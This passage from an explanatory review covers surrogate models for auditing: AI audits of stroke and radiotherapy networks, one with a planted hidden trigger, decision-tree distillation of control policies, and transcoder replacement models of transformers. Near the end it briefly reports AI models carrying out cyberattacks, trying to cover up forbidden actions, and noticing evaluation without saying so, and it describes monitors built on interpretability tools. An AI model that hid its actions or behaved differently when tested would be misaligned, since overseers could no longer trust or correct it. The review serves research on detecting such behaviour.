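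Heat maps and concept scores could confirm that a model relied on a tag or stripes if the user already knew to test for it. They were much less useful for detecting reliance on the blur, or when the user did not know what to test for. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. With any of the three explanations it was 3, so people were less confident but did not reject it. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw concept scores and were warned about irrelevant signals.

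Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations do contain the information, even if people can't see it. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relied on an irrelevant signal. On simple drawn shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But for each signal it was trained on explanations from 70 flawed and 70 sound models, so it had prior examples of that kind of flaw, unlike the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

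Astra's results are closest to those of the participants who were warned, because its prompt specified what kinds of problem to report. It could also test a suspicion by inventing new patients, whereas the participants had to judge from the explanations they saw. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these advantages mattered more.

### Whether it helps to see the weights

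A company may let an auditor query its model but refuse to share the weights. In the stroke study, having the weights made little difference. When Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of the two original neural networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

The companion study tested this more thoroughly, on networks with up to 38,401 weights that predict death after a brain haemorrhage. Liu and Yang simulated the patients, so they knew every true relationship in the data. When Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 audits of networks that had one, and it did as well from queries as from the weights. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it succeeded in every audit of networks with 353 weights but in only four of six audits of networks with 3,457.

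One of these networks learned its flaw from simulated training records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. As a result, it underestimated these women's risk. Astra identified the group in all six audits in which it could run calculations, three with the network's weights and three without. This suggests that Astra's success does not depend on the flaw being added to a model's output, although this network was small and its error was large.

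Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5, on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans and were supposed to follow four written rules. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks from the weights alone, without running any calculations. But it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to give a verdict, so, like Astra, it had difficulty recognising a model without flaws.

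Querying was faster here too. With at most 150 test requests and without access to the weights, Claude found the broken or altered rule in two to three minutes in each of the five networks tested for this. Each method found a hidden trigger in only one of three networks. The trigger made the network ignore a missing-structure warning when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

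The most reliable method used no language model. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the four rules as a program and compared its answers with the networks' on about 400,000 requests. The comparison took less than a second and separated every flawed network, including those with the trigger, from every healthy one. Nobody can do the same for a stroke model, because no written rules give the correct risk for each patient.

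## Control policies: replacing a neural network with a decision tree that can be verified

For a control system, unlike a stroke model, people can often state exactly what must never happen, such as a robot falling over or two drones colliding. The system's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. If the policy is simple enough, a program can check it against such a requirement for every possible state. Neural networks are usually too complicated for this, so researchers distil them into decision trees that can run in their place.

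The networks in this section are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. A decision tree that performs worse than the network it replaces therefore collects less reward.

### How small errors compound

A controller's action changes the state it faces next, whereas a surrogate's prediction about one borrower does not affect who applies next. Suppose a student steers a car slightly too far to the left, to a position its teacher never reached. The student's training data contain no examples of how to get back from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further off course.

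A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system earns one point per step for T steps, and the student picks a wrong action with probability ε on each step. If a wrong action forfeits the points for that step and all later ones, the expected total is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵀ

When mistakes are rare, the loss is about εT²/2, so doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the loss. A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose only εT.

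| Error rate per step | Steps | Points lost with instant recovery | Points lost with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.4 | 71 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 303 |

A student with 99% agreement, which would be excellent for a credit model, could therefore lose more than half the reward over 200 steps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite the general result that the lost reward over T steps can be as high as T²ε, where ε is the error rate on the teacher's own states. Most real tasks fall between the two columns, because some mistakes are harmless and others are fatal.

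### How VIPER works

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains the student on the states it reaches itself and concentrates on those where a mistake is expensive:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes, and record each state and the teacher's action.
2. Draw a sample from the records, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a decision tree to it.
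3. Run the tree. For every state it reaches, record the action that the teacher would have taken, and add this to the earlier records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, such as 80.
5. Test the trees from all the rounds and keep the best one.

Step 3 comes from an earlier method called DAgger. VIPER's main addition is the weight that determines how often each state appears in the sample:

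weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the teacher first takes action a and then continues as usual. Suppose V is 150 in two states of a pole-balancing task. In one, the pole is about to topple and the worst action would cut the expected total to 2, so the weight is 148. In the other, the pole is upright and the worst action would cut it only to 149, so the weight is 1.

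Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that counting how often a student disagrees with its teacher isn't enough to judge the student. A corridor has a large prize down a turning near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The teacher walks left and takes the turning. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the turning but misses the prize and earns nothing, while a student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the teacher.

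When a network doesn't estimate Q, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. This measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose. The weighting has a mathematical guarantee on performance, but the guarantee doesn't extend to decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

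| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. Cart-pole is so easy that a tree with one question and two answers is enough. On Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER.

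A tree with 769 nodes is still too large to read. As *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a person can trace the rules behind any one action in such a tree but can't work through the whole policy. The Pong tree also replaces only part of the network, because the network works directly from the screen image, while the tree needs another program to supply seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed.

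### What a tree makes provable

Each leaf of a decision tree covers the states that satisfy a short list of linear inequalities. If the physics of the task is also linear within each region, the tree and the physics can be written together as a set of linear conditions. A solver can then search for a starting state that leads to failure. If it proves there is none, the policy is safe for every starting state covered by the search, including those that no test run reached.

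Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom edge. Bastani and colleagues needed to prove only that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies each time it returns.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The team found they could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in such states or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle makes the task easier without changing the policy.

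The original network did not fail from that starting state, so distillation introduced the fault. The proof for the repaired tree applies only to the tree, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network loses from some other starting state.

Their other proofs are more limited. For cart-pole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten of 200 steps. They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, but both earned perfect rewards because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The team then distilled a different tree, not from the neural network but from a conventional controller that uses a model of the physics, and proved it stable close to the balance point.

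The third property is robustness, measured by how far the state can change before the policy chooses a different action. For the Atari Pong tree, each robustness calculation took under three seconds. The team compared this with Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a network trained to use the same seven numbers. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness is a weaker property than correctness because a robust policy can still choose the wrong action.

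### Trying to carry a proof back to the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to learn about neural networks by analyzing decision trees distilled from them. The networks steer five simulated drones around a 20 × 20 grid to capture three targets. The trees had about 1,800 decision nodes each and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of actions. A program calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision in a 200-step episode when the trees steer the drones, below the team's limit of 1%.

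Until a tree and its network first disagree, they behave identically. Their collision risks can therefore differ by no more than the chance that they disagree at some point in the episode, which gives

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + steps × disagreement rate = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. It would show that the network's risk is below 1% only if the network and the tree disagreed on no more than one action in about 29,000.

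The team instead ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide in the simulator, but it doesn't depend on the trees. The risk calculated for the trees is less certain than the toy Pong proof because it relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, that risk was 0.41%, with a worst-case estimation error of 1.68 percentage points. The paper describes the total as well below 1%, but the two figures add up to about 2%.

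### The performance cost on harder tasks

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, for *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). These students almost always matched their teacher networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, but on average did worse than them on simulated robots and Atari games. Some solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Students trained only on the teacher's states did worse than those trained with DAgger, as the calculation above suggests they would.

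Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree lost 44% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. VIPER's tree lost only 4% on half-cheetah, but it had several times as many nodes and a much weaker teacher. If the two versions of the task are comparable, the 2026 tree outscored the 2018 network, and the percentage lost grew because networks improved faster than trees. Ringer and Tokic attribute the loss to the limit on the number of leaves, but they describe fitting the trees to data that the teacher generated, so part of the loss may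 come from states that the tree reaches but the teacher doesn't.

One way to reduce the cost is to use a more flexible student. Each question in an ordinary tree concerns a single input, so a tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of many small steps. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, use a weighted sum of the inputs to choose between several small trees. For cart-pole, their student reduces to a single rule:

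go right if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart speed + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole's angular speed > −1

(The paper's definitions of the last two inputs are inconsistent, so their labels here follow the variable names.) This rule agrees with the network over 99% of the time, compared with 97% for VIPER's best tree. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. Both beat their teacher's 191, so some of their disagreements with it must have been improvements. But mixtures are slower to verify. Checking a cart-pole policy took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

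Another approach changes what the student learns. VIPER gives more weight to critical states, but within a state it treats all wrong actions alike. Li and colleagues instead build the tree to minimise the reward lost by each action, so a slightly worse action counts for less than a disastrous one. In a driving simulator, their best tree scored 16.0, against 16.6 for the network, 15.4 for a tree trained by plain imitation and 8.5 for random actions. Scores varied so much between runs that the gaps between the trees may be noise, and an average score doesn't show how often the car hit a pedestrian.

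Li and colleagues also give direct evidence that fidelity can be a poor guide to reward. They report that, on Atari Pong, a version of VIPER trained only on the teacher's states matched the fidelity of their own method but scored −7.6, while full VIPER scored 21.

A tree can match a network's reward and still have a drawback that the reward doesn't measure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project, distilled a pole-balancing network into a tree at most seven questions deep, adding noise to the network's actions so that the training data would include recoveries. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 tests, as the network did, but it switched the direction of its push rapidly where the network pushed smoothly, which would cause wear on a real machine. The project also claims to prove stability, but it describes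 swings of 0.5 radians, more than twice the angle at which the task counts the pole as fallen.

These robot and drone results all come from simulators. Some practical tasks may need only small trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that trees with up to 31 decision nodes came close to their teacher's reward on two weeks of held-out data.

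### Training the tree directly

A developer can also train the tree directly on the reward, without a teacher. This has an advantage when the tree must be small, because a small tree may copy a large network's best strategy badly, while direct training can find a different strategy that the tree can carry out. Direct training is difficult because standard methods adjust a model by tiny amounts, and a tree's yes-or-no questions don't change gradually.

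Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* and compared their results with those of a simplified form of VIPER. Their trees averaged about 50 nodes, while the distilled trees in the table averaged about 290.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
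| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (a swinging two-part arm) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Direct training did much better on the pendulum and about as well on the easy tasks, with far smaller trees. But *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) reports mixed results for another direct method. With trees limited to 16 leaves, it beat VIPER on cart-pole (494 to 367) but did worse on a version of the pendulum task (−628 to −207). VIPER's low cart-pole score may be partly due to the network it imitated, which averaged only 306.

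Both kinds of tree in Marton and colleagues' comparison failed at Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success. A lander has to balance height, speed and tilt against each other, which is awkward to express in tests that each check one input. Larger trees can succeed, like those above that scored 215 and 233.

A small tree may also work if it is pruned from a large one. Ringer and Tokic took a 1,024-leaf tree for a version of Lunar Lander with finer control, repeatedly removed the nodes it used least, and undid any cut that reduced the reward too much. The tree scored 237 at the start, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. Removing one more leaf lowered the score to 168. With scores this erratic, a developer who picks the best small tree should test it again on fresh episodes.

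When a small tree does work, reading it can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the reward. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. It succeeded every time, but its only rules were to follow the wall and avoid lava. None referred to the goal, which had always been in the same corner. When the team moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did neural networks trained on the same grid. After the team retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, it had rules for recognising the goal and solved the randomised grids.

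## Transformers: simplified copies that match on familiar inputs and fail on new ones

The tree that crossed the grid by following the wall was small enough to read, so its builders could see that it had no rule for finding the goal. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are far too large to read this way. Researchers who want to understand one often keep most of the network and replace one kind of part with something simpler. This altered copy usually matches the original on the kind of text its builders fitted it to, but an auditor also wants to know what the original will do in situations nobody has tried.

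A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and holds a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first move information between tokens. A head computes a query and a key for every token, and each token receives the most information from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token.

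### Matching brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compared small transformers with three kinds of simplified copy. The first uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most, and keeps only those. The second sorts the queries and keys into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of the nearest cluster, so that a person can go through the cases one by one. The team fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. The third, one-hot attention, needs no data and has each token take all its information from its single best match instead of from a weighted mixture.

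The transformers learned to balance brackets. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The network had two layers, and its solution resembled an algorithm people had already written by hand for this task. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. All the simplifications apply to the second layer.

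For the test on familiar inputs, the team reused arrangements of opening and closing brackets from the training set but changed the bracket types. The test on new inputs used either unseen arrangements or deeper nesting. The team scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets, where guessing from nearby text is hardest.

| Test sequences | Original network's accuracy | Copy with four dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
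|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 100% | Nearly always agrees | Agrees closely |
| New arrangements | Nearly 100% | Agrees much less often | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Agrees less often | Agrees less often, slightly more accurate |

The four-dimensional copy matched the original less well on new arrangements, so testing it only on familiar ones would wrongly suggest that four numbers per token explain the second layer's attention. The clustered copy had the same weakness. Even with eight dimensions, the copy did badly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original could handle.

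The dimensions that simplification keeps mostly capture coarse patterns, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or an even depth. That pattern is enough to distinguish depth 3 from depth 4, but distinguishing depth 3 from depth 5 requires finer detail. When the original and the eight-dimensional copy make mistakes at shallow depths, both tend to look two levels too high or too low, as a network relying on odd and even would. Beyond depth ten, their mistakes differ. The finer detail accounts for little of the variation in the queries and keys, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation discards it. Similarly, a surrogate for the stroke models could miss a serious flaw and still have a high R².

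One-hot attention fails differently. On deeply nested sequences, the original sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket and still predicts wrongly, because it also gives too much to others. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct bracket's match score is 5 points higher than that of every other token. Its share of the attention is then

share = e⁵ / (e⁵ + number of other tokens)

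The original model gives the correct bracket 88% of its attention when there are 20 other tokens and 43% when there are 200. At 43%, the bracket still gets far more attention than any other token, but most of the information comes from the other tokens combined. The simplified copy uses one-hot attention, which gives the correct bracket 100% in both cases, so it avoids a mistake that the original makes.

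### Completing computer code

The team repeated the experiment on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer on functions written in Java, with brackets nested at most three deep. They then reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and compared predictions on Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

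Agreement was consistently higher on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to be exact, such as when closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which nearby characters help to predict. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because programmers use each type of bracket in recognisable contexts, which give a network other clues.

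One of the 16 heads stood out because cutting its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. It appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

These figures count only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement is a mistake by the copy. The code experiment could not have detected a copy that generalises better than the original, and only the bracket experiment provides evidence of that kind of failure. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the team simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying many together could produce larger gaps.

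### What each kind of failure would do to an audit

A copy that generalises worse than the original makes the original look less capable than it is. This causes a false alarm when an auditor is checking whether the model will work reliably on new cases, but it is dangerous when the auditor is checking whether the model could do something harmful in a new setting, because they may wrongly conclude that it can't.

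A copy that generalises better than the network hides the network's unreliability. An auditor who used the one-hot copy would slightly overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting. An auditor who read only a description of the copy, "find the latest unmatched bracket", might expect no mistakes, but the network gets about a quarter of deeply nested brackets wrong.

Auditors can't correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction, because two simplifications of the same network erred in opposite directions. Testing on new inputs helps, but the choice of inputs matters, since one-hot attention passed the test on new arrangements and failed on new depths. Friedman and colleagues mention a parallel from neuroscience, where early research on the retina used simple bars and grids. Those images could not have revealed that some cells respond only to an object moving differently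 from its background.

### Swapping in transcoders

Simplified attention leaves the MLPs unexplained. Their neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that learns to turn the same inputs into the same outputs using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Rome. Training minimises

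(transcoder's output − MLP's output)² + λ × penalty for active features

This is the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity from the first section, with complexity measured by the number of active features. A network with transcoders in place of all its MLPs is called a replacement model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement models used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

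Reconstruction error measures how far each transcoder's output is from the MLP's, relative to the size of the MLP's output. It averaged about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Whole-model agreement, a harder test, measures how often the replacement model, running on its own, gives the same most likely next token as the original. It was only 50% for the research model.

The drop occurs because errors build up from layer to layer, a problem also seen in control policies. The transcoders learned from the original's internal numbers, but in the replacement model each one receives inputs that earlier transcoders have already distorted. The 50% also comes from a deliberately hard set of tokens, which excluded those the original got wrong and those it predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

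*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replacement model for the small model Qwen-3 0.6B matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time. This is far higher than Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't comparable because the paper studied prompts with a fixed format, in which the model stores or retrieves facts about a user. The agreement rate was also a poor guide to whether the replacement model could explain the original. Switching off the ten features that seemed most important for storing a fact affected the original no more than switching off random features, and the same was true for retrieving a fact. The small model may spread this work over many features, or do it in attention, which the method doesn't explain.

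### Exact on one prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time on hard tokens is a weak basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues add a correction. For a single prompt, they run the original, record what each transcoder gets wrong, and put the difference back:

MLP's output = transcoder's output + error term

They also fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep the numbers in range, at their values in the original model. The result, called a local replacement model, matches the original exactly on that prompt. Useless transcoders would also produce an exact match, with larger error terms, so the match is no evidence that the transcoders are good. An error term is a list of numbers, with no explanation of what it represents or how the network computed it.

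The team draws an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node adds to the next. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for producing that word's first letter, and these lead to a feature for producing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence. The team suspects that it mainly affects the network's attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

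Two scores measure how much such a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose the path from the prompt to the output has three steps, and at each step 10% of the input comes from error terms. The completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, because it counts only paths that avoid error terms at every step. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even when a good part of the answer can't be traced back to the prompt.

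| Model and transcoders | Prompts | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, cross-layer | One example | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, separate for each layer | The same example | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | Several | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

The last row comes from Draye, Palit and colleagues' *CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders. They used different models from Anthropic's, so their higher scores don't show that their transcoders are better. They also tried to train transcoders directly for a high replacement score instead of low reconstruction error, but the results were unstable.

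Making a graph readable lowers the scores further. An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With 55 nodes, the default setting, it was 0.70, and with 27 nodes it was 0.58.

### Does the original work the same way?

Even a graph without error terms could describe a way of computing the answer that the original model doesn't use. To check, researchers change a feature and see whether the original responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew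 considerably over further layers.

On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders fitted separately to each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read. If the original model does go back and forth between the city and the country, the shorter graph hides it.

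Tests like these can also confirm a graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked Qwen-3 models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The graph for the 14-billion-parameter model suggested that a feature for "accountant" was already active and led the model to choose "an" over "a". Switching off such features in the original models lowered performance on sentences that needed "an", and strengthening them in cases the models had got wrong improved it. Performance on sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, probably because "a" is the models' default.

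### Editing a fact into the model

Another way to test a copy is to change the original slightly and see whether the copy can express the change. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) did this by editing single facts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. (This is Edward Friedman, not the Dan Friedman of the bracket study.) The edits adjust weights in several layers so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance, instead of Paris. Friedman and Song used the same transcoders, trained on the unedited model, to build graphs before and after the edit.

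Over 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much. The graph still ended in the right answer because the error terms always make up any difference, but the lower replacement score means that more of the influence on that answer now started at error terms. Friedman and Song think the error terms account for what the transcoders could not express, though they acknowledge that they infer this from two summary scores.

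An auditor who reuses an old copy after a company has updated its model would not find the problem by checking the copy on general text, because the copy deteriorates only where the model has changed. Friedman and Song also fine-tuned the transcoders on the edited model's activity as it processed ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the replacement score did not recover.

Comparing the two graphs still showed a good deal about the edit. For the Eiffel Tower, a feature that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" was among those that disappeared, and one for Roman mythology was among those that appeared. But across 500 edits, an average of 94% of the features in the new graph counted as new, far too many to read. The researchers therefore kept only features that had changed more than almost any feature did on prompts about other facts, which left 14%. Some of these turned up after a dozen unrelated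 edits and probably reflect the editing method rather than the edited fact.

In a further test on 24 edits, activating the most affected 5% of the new features in the unedited model pushed it towards the new answer more strongly than activating equally many of the graph's most influential features. Both sets of features suppressed the old answer about equally well. An auditor could use the comparison to find out roughly what has changed, but couldn't be sure of having found every change.

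### Are transcoders better than the original neurons?

Researchers adopted transcoders because individual neurons seemed too entangled to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) tested whether neurons could be used instead, comparing them with 13 publicly available sets of transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Their method keeps roughly the 50 most active neurons for each token, sets the rest to zero and adjusts the result with one trained linear map.

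The pruned neurons did badly without the linear map, reconstructing the MLP's output less accurately than a constant guess. With the map, they reproduced the model's predicted probabilities better than the transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoder training minimises reconstruction error, but that error is a poor way to choose between copies if the aim is to match the whole model's behaviour.

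Many transcoder features also closely matched a single neuron. In the later layers of most models, these features accounted for around half of all feature activity. They reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. The other features varied more from run to run, which makes it doubtful that they describe something definite in the original model.

Transcoders were still much better than neurons at picking out specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the text that activated the chosen feature most strongly contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Transcoder features were also easier to interpret at lower activation levels, where neurons respond to a wider range of things, though the two were about equally easy to interpret when highly active. An auditor would have to decide whether more specific labels justify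 using a less faithful copy.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that they can study networks directly instead of training a second model to approximate them. An auditor would then have only descriptions of the original network's parts to check, not a second model.

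*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a Goodfire result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction loss by 2.9% in models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. That increase seems small, but it is an average, so the loss could have risen more on rare inputs, which is where Dan Friedman and colleagues' copies failed.

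### Building readable transformers from the start

Developers can also design a transformer to be readable, so that no copy is needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, the part of the network that did the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. But making a model of a given size sparser made it less capable, and sparse models needed far more computation than ordinary models of equal ability. The team had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas leading language models have many billions.

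In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer during training, for example to one-hot attention, so that software could afterwards convert it into readable Python code. On small tasks such as sorting and recognising balanced brackets, the programs did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. Each program matches its network exactly, but the method works only for networks trained under these restrictions, so it can't convert an existing language model.

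### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into readable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such a complete account has proved difficult to achieve. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

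Much of the case for the change is that it is urgent. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to a particular action, which is a narrower question than how the whole network works.

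Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. Anthropic's auditors used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed these findings by other methods, which was sensible because the training rewards accurate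 recovery of the numbers, not true descriptions. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results show that transcoders have a similar weakness.

Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

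## Language models that can only be queried

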